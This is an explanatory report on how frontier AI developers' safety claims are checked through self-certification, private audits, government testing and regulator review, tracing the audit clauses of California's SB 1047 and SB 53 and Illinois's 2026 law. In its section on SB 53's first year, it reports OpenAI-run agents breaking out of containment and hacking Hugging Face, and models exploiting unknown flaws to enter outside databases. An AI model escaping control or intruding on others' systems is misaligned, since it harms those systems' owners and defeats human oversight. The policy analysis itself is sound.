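# Third-party audits and government testing of frontier AI, between regulator review and self-certification

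## What are regulator review, self-certification and third-party checking?

Regulator review, self-certification and third-party checking are ways of deciding whether an AI developer has judged its model's dangers correctly. The question arises for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lawmakers often define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test them for severe risks, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses such risks and what it will do when a model crosses a stated threshold. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) report that twelve companies have such a policy.

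Under self-certification, the developer assesses itself and declares that it complies, and nobody outside has to check first. Under regulator review, a public authority examines the developer's assessment and can act on its own judgment. Under third-party checking, the assessor is a person or body that is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result, in practice a private auditor or a government testing institute. Lawmakers have not settled on one arrangement. California's SB 1047 would have required outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and the law that followed, SB 53, does not require them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for external evaluators in certain cases. Most recently in the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31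 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

### One claim under four regimes

Developers' real claims tend to be narrower than a blanket statement that a new model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

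Under self-certification, the developer's staff choose the tests, run them, decide what result would count as dangerous and publish a summary, with little or no outside checking. The law can add a penalty for lying. The scheme in Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) would have required the largest developers to publish a framework and certify their own compliance with it, and would have made it illegal to lie about that compliance. This ban would not have covered a company that sincerely misjudged its model's knowledge of virology.

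A private auditor starts from the same claim and asks for the evidence behind it, including the test questions, the transcripts and the notes of the experts who tried to get help from the model. An audit checks an organisation's conduct and claims against a standard and ends in a signed report. The closest real example is a review by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models. It examined a different claim by Anthropic, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic gave the reviewers non-public material, and in the first version of their review they concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk may still have been low, since the reviewers were judging the argument. A reviewer in METR's position can publish such a finding but cannot hold back a model.

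In government testing, staff at a public institute run their own tests on a model before its release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both do this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But where testing is voluntary, the developer decides whether to give the institute access to the model and, after testing, whether to release it.

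A regulator's staff can read the developer's file and any outside reports, ask for more information, and act on what they find. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) listed powers that a US agency might hold: fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under an optional safeguard in the proposal, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding of significant risk by the developer or the evaluator, and not on its own assessment of the risk. An agency with that limit could not block the imagined model merely because its own biologists disbelieved the claim.

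### Who checks, who pays, who sees, who acts

Debates about these regimes mix up four questions: who does the checking, who chooses and pays the checker, what the checker may see, and who acts on the result. The answer to one doesn't determine the others. For example, CAISI and a licensing agency are both public bodies, but only the agency could stop a release. The table gives the usual answers, though some laws differ.

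| Regime | Who checks? | Who chooses and pays? | What may the checker see? | Who acts on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The developer's own staff | The developer | Everything inside the company; the public sees what the company publishes | The developer; a regulator or court if the declaration is false |
| Private audit | An outside firm or non-profit | Usually the developer | Whatever the contract or the law grants | The developer, unless a law attaches consequences |
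| Government testing | A public institute | The state | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The developer, where testing is voluntary |
| Regulator review | A public authority | The state | Whatever the law lets the authority demand | The authority, subject to the courts |

Homewood and colleagues consider accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, security firms and specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research as possible checkers. One option they suggest is pairing a large accounting firm with an evaluator. This makes sense because few accountants can test a model for knowledge of pathogens, and most model testers lack experience checking whether a large company follows its own procedures.

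An auditor is independent if it gains nothing from reaching one conclusion over another, so it matters who pays it. Brundage and colleagues ask that individual auditors hold no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, and that audit firms avoid relying on any single client for a material share of revenue. A company's internal audit department does not meet their standard, however separate it is from the product teams. Most auditing in other industries, however, follows the auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Fixing the fee in advance removes only part of the pressure, because the auditor may still expect to lose the next contract, or its access, if it writes a harsh report.

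Auditors who give in to that pressure are captured, meaning they serve the company they audit instead of the people who rely on the report. This can happen without a bribe and perhaps without a conscious decision. Many assessors of AI models are small organisations, which makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*. Anthropic's June proposal describes a related danger, "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers.

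Access means what the checker can examine, and how freely. With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and reads the answers. With white-box access, the tester can examine everything inside, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data. Grey-box access falls between the two. Access can also include records and staff interviews. The type of access makes a large difference when testing the biological-weapons claim. If a public chatbot refuses a question about a pathogen, the refusal may come from a filter, and the tester learns little about what the model would offer if someone got around it. Testers who want an upper bound on the danger need a version without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade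 how much confidence an audit can support.

Developers have a fair reason to be cautious about giving outside reviewers access. Homewood and colleagues recall an Amazon Web Services insider who spotted a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later exploited it to reach Capital One's banking data. Access is also hard to combine with independence, because the people with the most access to a frontier developer work for it, while those with no stake in it mostly see only public information.

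Someone must then decide how to respond to the finding. Homewood and colleagues set out three responses when a company has broken its own framework: carry on, delay certain steps until the company complies in the areas that matter most, or delay them until it complies in all areas. In a voluntary review, the company chooses. A law can take that choice away, but only if someone is able to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that a proposed requirement to make release depend on an assessment would bind only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

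### Compliance, capability and adequacy

Checkers also differ in what they check. A compliance audit of the biological-weapons claim checks whether the company kept its promise by running the tests named in its framework on time and following its own rule about release. A model evaluation measures what the model can do, for example by comparing how far people get on a laboratory task with and without its help. A judgment of adequacy assesses whether the promise itself was good enough, including the threshold and the choice of tests.

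A company can comply fully with a weak commitment. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but the company later reworded it to cover AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By Anthropic's own account, its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift and still do not meet the new threshold. An auditor checking compliance against the current wording could honestly find nothing wrong. There may be a good answer to whether the new threshold is adequate, but a compliance audit will not provide it.

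A reassuring model evaluation leaves just as many questions open. The model may be harmless even though the company skipped half the tests it promised, which would matter a good deal for the next model. Brundage and colleagues describe abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Auditors may correctly clear the public product while the company's staff use a less restricted version. The result would still be correct if the company connected a new tool or loosened a filter the week after the test, or if thieves copied the weights and ran the model with no filters.

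Outsiders can use public documents to judge whether a company's safety framework is adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, scores published frameworks against a set of criteria. A high score shows that a policy is well designed, but the company may not follow it. Checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are still scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three reasons: most frameworks are recent, public information is limited, and no standardised external audit exists.

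These categories are harder to distinguish because people use the terms loosely. EY's *AI assessments*, a policy paper from an accounting firm that sells such work, notes that people have applied the word "audit" to everything from conformity checks to investigative journalism. It sorts assessments into governance (are the right policies, processes and people in place?), conformity (does the system meet the rules?) and performance (how well does it work?). Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, instead distinguishes producing facts from analysing evidence. A model evaluation produces facts, while METR's review of Anthropic's report analysed evidence that came largely from the company. Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills seem so different, and counts *Frontier AI Auditing* among the papers that conflate them.

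### The case for each arrangement

Supporters of self-certification argue that the developer knows the model best and can change its tests as soon as they stop working. In its 2025 transparency proposal, Anthropic warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them. But self-certification creates a conflict of interest, because the people judging whether a model is safe to release work for a company that wants to release it. About a year after its transparency proposal, Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer sufficient and that governments needed a more substantial role.

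The argument for regulators is that they have legitimacy and power. A public authority answers to voters and courts, can demand documents that a company would prefer to withhold, and can attach consequences to what it finds. But it may lack skilled staff. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise, and that the pace of AI development makes the problem worse.

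Private auditors are meant to provide expertise without the need for a large state agency. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, want "a competitive market of independent verifiers" instead of fixed rules, as one put it in a press release carried by Capitol Releases. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution, though they want governments to set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones. Several of them work for organisations that would do the auditing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour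 much.

Hiring an outside assessor does not fix bad tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Regulators and developers face the same difficulty.

The arguments for regulator review, self-certification and third-party checking conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions, such as who runs the tests and who makes the final decision. Speed and expertise are reasons to let the developer run tests, but poor reasons to let it make the final decision. Legal power is a reason to give that decision to a public authority, but civil servants need not run every test. Anthropic's June proposal combines all three approaches: the developer certifies its compliance each year, an outside evaluator publishes a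 review of the developer's risk report, and an agency can seek remedies.

The middle layer may not have to be private. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors built from nothing. With so few companies to examine, staffing the work is less of a concern for a state. A competitive market is also less promising, because an auditor with only five possible clients can hardly afford to lose one.

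## What audits did SB 1047 require, and why did SB 53 leave them out?

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required frontier AI developers to undergo a yearly outside audit. It passed both houses of the California legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. In July he accepted an amendment adding audits, but the requirement was removed by early September. The law Newsom signed at the end of that month lets each company decide whether to have outsiders check its work.

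The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and to expensive modified versions of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.

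Some of these duties already allowed for outside checks. The protocol had to state its requirements clearly enough for a third party to tell whether the company had followed them. The company also had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them.

### The audit clause, step by step

Section 22603(e) of SB 1047 would have required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to retain a third-party auditor every year to check its compliance with "the requirements of this section". Under those requirements, the developer would have had to follow its own protocol, take reasonable care, and avoid releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section would therefore have had to judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, as well as whether it had carried them out, and a company that fully followed a weak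 protocol could still have failed. In practice, auditors might have done less, because the bill asked them to assess the developer's "steps to comply", which a cautious audit firm could have read as a review of procedures.

Under SB 1047, the developer would have chosen and paid the auditor. The bill did not define independence or list the relationships that would disqualify a firm. It required audits "consistent with best practices for auditors" and left the details to a state agency.

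The auditor would have had a right to the unredacted materials its work required, including the full protocol and the test records. The clause does not mention access to the model, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests might have needed the developer's consent or a regulation granting access.

The auditor then had to write a report with four parts:

1. a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
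2. any instances of non-compliance, with recommendations for improving the company's policies and processes;
3. a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it had appointed senior staff to ensure compliance and given them the power to do so;
4. the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The third part would have let an auditor report a problem even if every test so far had gone well, for example that the executive in charge of safety had no power to delay a launch.

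SB 1047 would have required the developer to publish the report and send the published version to the Attorney General. The developer could have redacted only what it reasonably needed to withhold to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. It would have had to keep the full version for as long as it offered the model plus five years, and the Attorney General could have asked for it. The state's copy would have been exempt from California's public records law. The public would therefore have relied on the company's own redactions, but the Attorney General could have compared the two versions to see whether the company had hidden something embarrassing by calling it a trade secret.

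The Government Operations Agency, a state department, had to issue binding rules for audits by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, "to ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness of the auditing process". The first audits were due to begin a year before that deadline, so auditors might have done the first round with only best practices that hardly existed to guide them. The rules also had to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, and needed the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. One seat on the board was for someone from the AI industry, although no member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

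The clause also contains a wrong cross-reference. It requires auditors to follow regulations issued under subdivision (d) of the agency's section, but subdivision (d) covers computing thresholds, and the audit rules are in subdivision (e). A court would probably have disregarded the mistake.

### A signed statement beside the audit

SB 1047 also required self-certification. Section 22603(f) required the developer to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first was due within 30 days of the model's first use or release.

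In the statement, the company had to assess what critical harms the model might reasonably cause, how severe they might be, and the risk that its protocol would fail to prevent them even if everyone followed it. The signing officer also had to explain how they had verified compliance, describing the materials they had read and the tests behind the statement, and giving contact details for any third parties they had relied on.

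Each document would have been a check on the other. If the officer declared full compliance in March and the auditor listed five failures in June, the Attorney General would have had a reason to ask for the unredacted report and, if necessary, to sue. But neither document had to exist before the model went on sale, and no auditor or official had to approve the release, though the state could punish a bad release or ask a court to stop it.

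### How the start date moved from 2028 to 2026

An earlier version of the bill would have given auditors that power of approval. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), set out amendments that would have started audits on 1 January 2028. From then on, a developer would have needed an auditor's certificate of compliance before using a covered model or making it available. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors, reviewed developers' own yearly certifications and charged fees to cover its costs.

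The committee's staff said that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". This was accurate in the narrow sense that a private firm would have issued the certificate. But the state would have decided which firms were accredited, and if all of them had refused a certificate, the developer could not lawfully have released its model.

By the end of August, amendments had made the start date for audits two years earlier and removed the certificate, the accreditation scheme and the Frontier Model Division. The audits would have mattered less because, although an auditor could report that a company had broken the law, the company could keep selling the model while the Attorney General decided what to do.

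### What a violation would have cost

The bill tied a developer's penalty to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at market prices for cloud computing. The cap was 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. For a model with $100 million of training compute, this gives:

- first violation: 0.10 × $100 million = up to $10 million;
- each later violation: 0.30 × $100 million = up to $30 million.

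The bill covered newly trained models only if their training compute cost more than $100 million, so these are roughly the lowest caps their developers would have faced. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

These penalties would have applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that skipped its audit without any of these results would not have owed them. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the audit and award damages and legal costs.

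Auditors faced much lower caps on penalties than developers did. One paragraph of the bill covered both auditors and operators of large computing clusters, and it capped penalties at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. Read literally, the $50,000 cap applies only to violations of section 22604, which governs computing clusters, so an auditor's cap for a first violation has to be inferred. If it was $50,000, it was 1/200 of the smallest cap for a developer. Whether these penalties would deter a lenient auditor depends on how much the client's business is worth.

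A stranger flaw in the same paragraph is that it penalises auditors who violate paragraph (6) of the audit clause, without requiring proof of intent. Paragraph (6) is the developer's duty to publish the report and show the Attorney General the full version, which an auditor cannot break. The ban on knowing misrepresentation by auditors is in paragraph (7), so perhaps the drafters renumbered the clause late and missed a reference. The effect would probably have been small, because the bill also penalised auditors who broke the rest of the clause intentionally or recklessly, and an auditor who knowingly misrepresents a finding does so intentionally.

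### The veto

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of California's representatives in Congress took the unusual step of intervening in state legislation to oppose the bill. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed it.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 had little to do with audits. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system whether or not it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their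 capabilities were heading.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. He objected to which models the bill covered. A bill with a different scope could have addressed that objection and kept the audit requirement, so the veto does not explain why SB 53 lacks one.

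### What the working group recommended

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), endorsed no particular bill and took "trust but verify" as its guiding idea.

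The trust part means letting developers design their own safety practices and requiring them to disclose what they do. The group argued that disclosure would not be enough, because a company can disclose only what it knows, and it doubted that developers alone could fully understand the risks of a technology this new and widely used. It also pointed to tobacco companies, which had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Energy companies had run internal simulations that predicted lasting harm, and the group argued that stronger outside assessment could have helped policymakers limit the damage.

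It claimed three advantages for third-party evaluation. Thousands of people are willing to look for flaws in AI models, far more than any company employs. They come from more varied backgrounds, so they notice different problems. They are also independent, by which the group meant free of "commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers".

That last definition makes it harder to cite the group in support of paid audits. The group classed testers who work under contract to a developer separately, as "second-party contractors". The auditor in SB 1047, retained and paid by the company, looks much more like a second party than a third. The point about numbers also fits many outside researchers better than a few audit firms. But an auditor has a legal right to read the company's internal documents, which outside researchers lack. The group's evidence from tobacco and energy supports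 that right fairly well, because in both industries the damaging information was in company files.

The group thought verification could help developers too. A company that could show it followed good practice might face less exposure in court, and publicly verified safety measures might push competitors into a "race to the top". The group suggested that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutions for standardised testing. It also reported that people who commented on its March 2025 draft said outside evaluation was immature and lacked standards and a science of measurement, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models they were meant to assess.

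### How SB 53 gained an audit clause

Wiener revised SB 53 based on the group's recommendations. In a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he announced amendments that would require the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report on each model they released, but the amended bill did not require audits.

A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held a hearing on the bill. Its July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), compared disclosure without checking to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to an amendment that required large developers to retain an independent auditor at least once a year from 1 January 2030.

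Under the 2025 amendment, the auditor would have answered only two questions: whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol over the past year, and whether any part of the protocol was too vague for anyone to tell. The second question is useful because a company can avoid breaking a promise by wording it loosely. But the auditor would not have assessed whether the protocol was any good, even though the committee staff who drafted the clause had written that it was in the public interest to evaluate whether developers used appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk. SB 1047's auditor would have had a statutory standard of reasonable care to apply, while the amendment's auditor would have had only the company's own protocol.

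The amendment was otherwise more careful than its predecessor. Every audit team had to include at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models. The auditor could see everything the developer had produced to comply with the law and any other reasonably necessary materials. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor had to send the Attorney General a summary that fairly presented the outcome, and could not knowingly misrepresent or omit a material fact in either the summary or the report.

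The public would have learned very little from these audits. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, with no duty to publish it. The summary was exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General's annual report could include only anonymised and combined information. With so few companies in scope, readers might have guessed from the totals who had failed, but they could not have looked up a particular developer's result. An auditor who broke the rules would have risked a penalty of at most $10,000.

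The late start was a concession to doubts about the market. The committee's staff accepted that there might not be enough qualified auditors yet but, unlike the critics, saw this as a reason to require audits. They argued that a market serving the public good may never develop if nobody has to buy its services, and that creating the demand is a proper task for government. A fixed date would give audit firms about four years to hire and train people. The argument is plausible, but the choice of 2030 looks too cautious in retrospect, because in 2026 six companies agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of that year. Their agreement shows that they expected to find auditors, though not that those auditors would be competent.

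### Who wanted the audits removed?

The committee approved the bill 10–0, but the audit requirement was removed less than two months later. When SB 53 came back in September, a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed the audit requirement first among the provisions cut "to address opposition concerns". It did not name anyone who had asked for that cut.

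The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless its author made further changes. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. The letters printed by the committee do not show that the industry wanted the audits removed, though that is a reasonable inference. The July letters addressed a version of the bill that did not yet include audits, and the joint letter from September addressed a version that no longer did.

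The industry's published complaints were about issues other than audits. The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that detailed protocols would divert effort from real harms to hypothetical ones. The California Chamber's coalition argued that size was a poor measure of danger and that publishing details of a company's cybersecurity was like a bank putting the location of its cameras online. The cybersecurity complaint is, if anything, an argument for audits, because an auditor bound to confidentiality can examine security measures that nobody should publish. The final law removed the audit requirement and kept a reduced version of the public disclosure.

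The argument directed most clearly at audits was that the market for them was immature. Commenters had raised this with the working group, and it had come up over other California bills on AI auditing. It was a serious objection to requiring audits from 2026, but a much weaker one to requiring them from 2030, a date the committee had chosen in response to this concern.

The committee's staff made the fullest case for audits, and few, if any, others fought for them in the record of the hearings. In July the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, and allied groups wrote a letter of support explaining how SB 53 carried out four of the working group's recommendations, but audits were not among the four. In September, after the audits were cut, Anthropic wrote in support of the narrowed bill and praised its use of disclosure in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."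 Pressure for audits grew after the bill passed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state might be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. If nobody outside a company looks at its records, the Attorney General will mostly learn about violations that are too big to hide.

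The amendments that removed the audits also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million a year, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to update the definition of who the law covered. Wiener had seen a stronger bill vetoed a year earlier. He seems to have traded audits that were more than four years away for a bill that could become law, although neither analysis gives his reasons.

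### What SB 53 still asks about outside evaluators

SB 53 requires large developers to tell the public about their use of outside evaluators, but it does not require developers to use any. A large developer's published safety framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When the company releases a new frontier model, its transparency report must also state the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Two accounts of the law as signed confirm this second duty. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes it as disclosing the extent of evaluators' involvement, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as disclosing their role.

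The July text would have required a developer to disclose how much time and access it gave an outside evaluator before release, whether the evaluator was independent, and what limits it placed on the assessment or on the evaluator's freedom to talk to the public or to officials. None of these requirements survived as a separate duty. Suppose a company gives a testing firm three days with a heavily filtered model and makes the firm sign a confidentiality agreement. Under the July text, readers of the transparency report would have learned about the three days and the agreement. Under the law as passed, the company may be able to satisfy its duty with a short summary stating that an outside firm tested the model for biological and cyber risks, which wouldn't tell readers whether the test was serious.

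The requirements for making a company's tests repeatable also became weaker. SB 1047 required records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing. The July version of SB 53 only required developers to disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The September version's list of required contents doesn't include that disclosure.

Outside evaluators also lost a legal protection. The July text barred developers from using contracts to stop the firms that assessed their risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. By September, amendments had removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, and committee staff noted that the provisions would not protect auditors or red-teamers (people who test a model by attacking it). Employees who assess such risks are better protected than outsiders hired to do the same work.

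The law does give voluntary promises some force. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and each failure can cost it up to $1 million. If the framework promises an outside evaluation before every major release, skipping one is a violation, so the company's lawyers may think it safest to promise little. The company can also drop the promise from its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The ban on materially false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

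| | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | SB 53, July 2025 amendment | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2030 | None |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the bill's safety duties, including reasonable care | Substantial compliance with the company's own protocol, and the protocol's clarity | Nothing |
| What the public sees | Redacted report | Anonymised, combined information | The company's summary of evaluators' involvement |
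| What the Attorney General gets | Redacted report, and the full one on request | High-level summary | No audit report |
| Top penalty for a developer | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Top penalty for an auditor | $10 million for related violations | $10,000 | None |

### The audit clause that New York dropped

New York lawmakers were writing their own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, at the same time. In its July analysis, California's privacy committee called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the two bills, because RAISE would have required large developers to undergo independent audits of their compliance. The committee treated this as a reason for California to require audits too.

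The New York bill was a weaker precedent than it seemed, because the committee was citing an earlier print and New York dropped the audit clause before enacting the law. The committee's September comparison of the two bills no longer mentions audits. Both states considered requiring a yearly independent audit but enacted laws based on disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, although Illinois also requires audits.

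### The first year under SB 53

SB 53's first public test came when AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Pho, the state took the position that the incident fell below the law's threshold for a mandatory report, and Wiener said Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

The 2025 amendments help explain that outcome. In July, SB 53 counted a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it caused death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. By September, the definition covered only death and bodily injury. A break-in at another company's computers can do a lot of damage without hurting anyone. SB 1047 instead required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, among other things, a model acting on its own without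 a user's request. The hack might well have met that test, though OpenAI could have disputed whether it increased the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

The missing audits may not have helped. The July amendment would not have required an audit until 2030, so removing that requirement did not directly affect what the state knew in 2026. SB 1047's audits would have started by 2026, and an auditor reviewing OpenAI's controls might have noticed weak containment. The auditor might also have missed the problem or, because the audits were yearly, reported it only after the event.

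*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper and the most thorough assessment of SB 53 so far, calls the law "a critical first step" and defends its basic design. It argues that governments can entrench bad policies by acting too early but can leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, with companies disclosing what they do and why, and public bodies checking their claims. The paper points out that dangers that seemed hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, including models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

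They write that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two concern the "verify" half of "trust but verify", which lost its audit requirement. Under the September text, the state's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, while the Attorney General can sue. The committee's account of the law lists no express right for either office to demand a company's unredacted framework or test records. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the right to demand the unredacted protocol.

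The Carnegie assessment has ties to the working group whose approach it evaluates. Singer also helped write the group's 2025 report. Cuéllar, who co-led the group and helped write the assessment, has since joined Anthropic. Another of the assessment's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI. The assessment discloses all of these moves. People with this background know the law unusually well but also have reasons to think well of it, so their call for stronger verification carries more weight than their praise.

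Newsom has since moved towards the kind of oversight he once rejected. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an executive order of 18 September 2026 that told state agencies to speed up work on the state's new audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. On 18 November, the governor's office announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

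## What do the audit laws and pledges of 2026 require?

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier AI developers to undergo outside audits, and the requirement starts in 2028. Two California laws signed in September 2026 deal with the people who perform audits but do not require developers to hire them. Six companies have each promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would rely on private auditors nationally.

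Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Most of it follows the California and New York laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. It adds a yearly audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first such mandate in the country.

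California's legislators had dropped a similar clause a year earlier, amid doubts about whether enough qualified auditors existed. Illinois kept its clause, and the bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work. His claim is more convincing for checking company controls, where the accounting firms have experience, than for judging a virology test.

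Legislators delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how companies could protect their secrets. These amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency.

### Which companies must undergo an Illinois audit?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the usual threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

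Only a "large frontier developer" needs an audit. This is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Google and Meta are far above that figure. A new laboratory with few customers could fall below it, however capable or dangerous its model, unless its affiliates had enough revenue to bring the total above the threshold.

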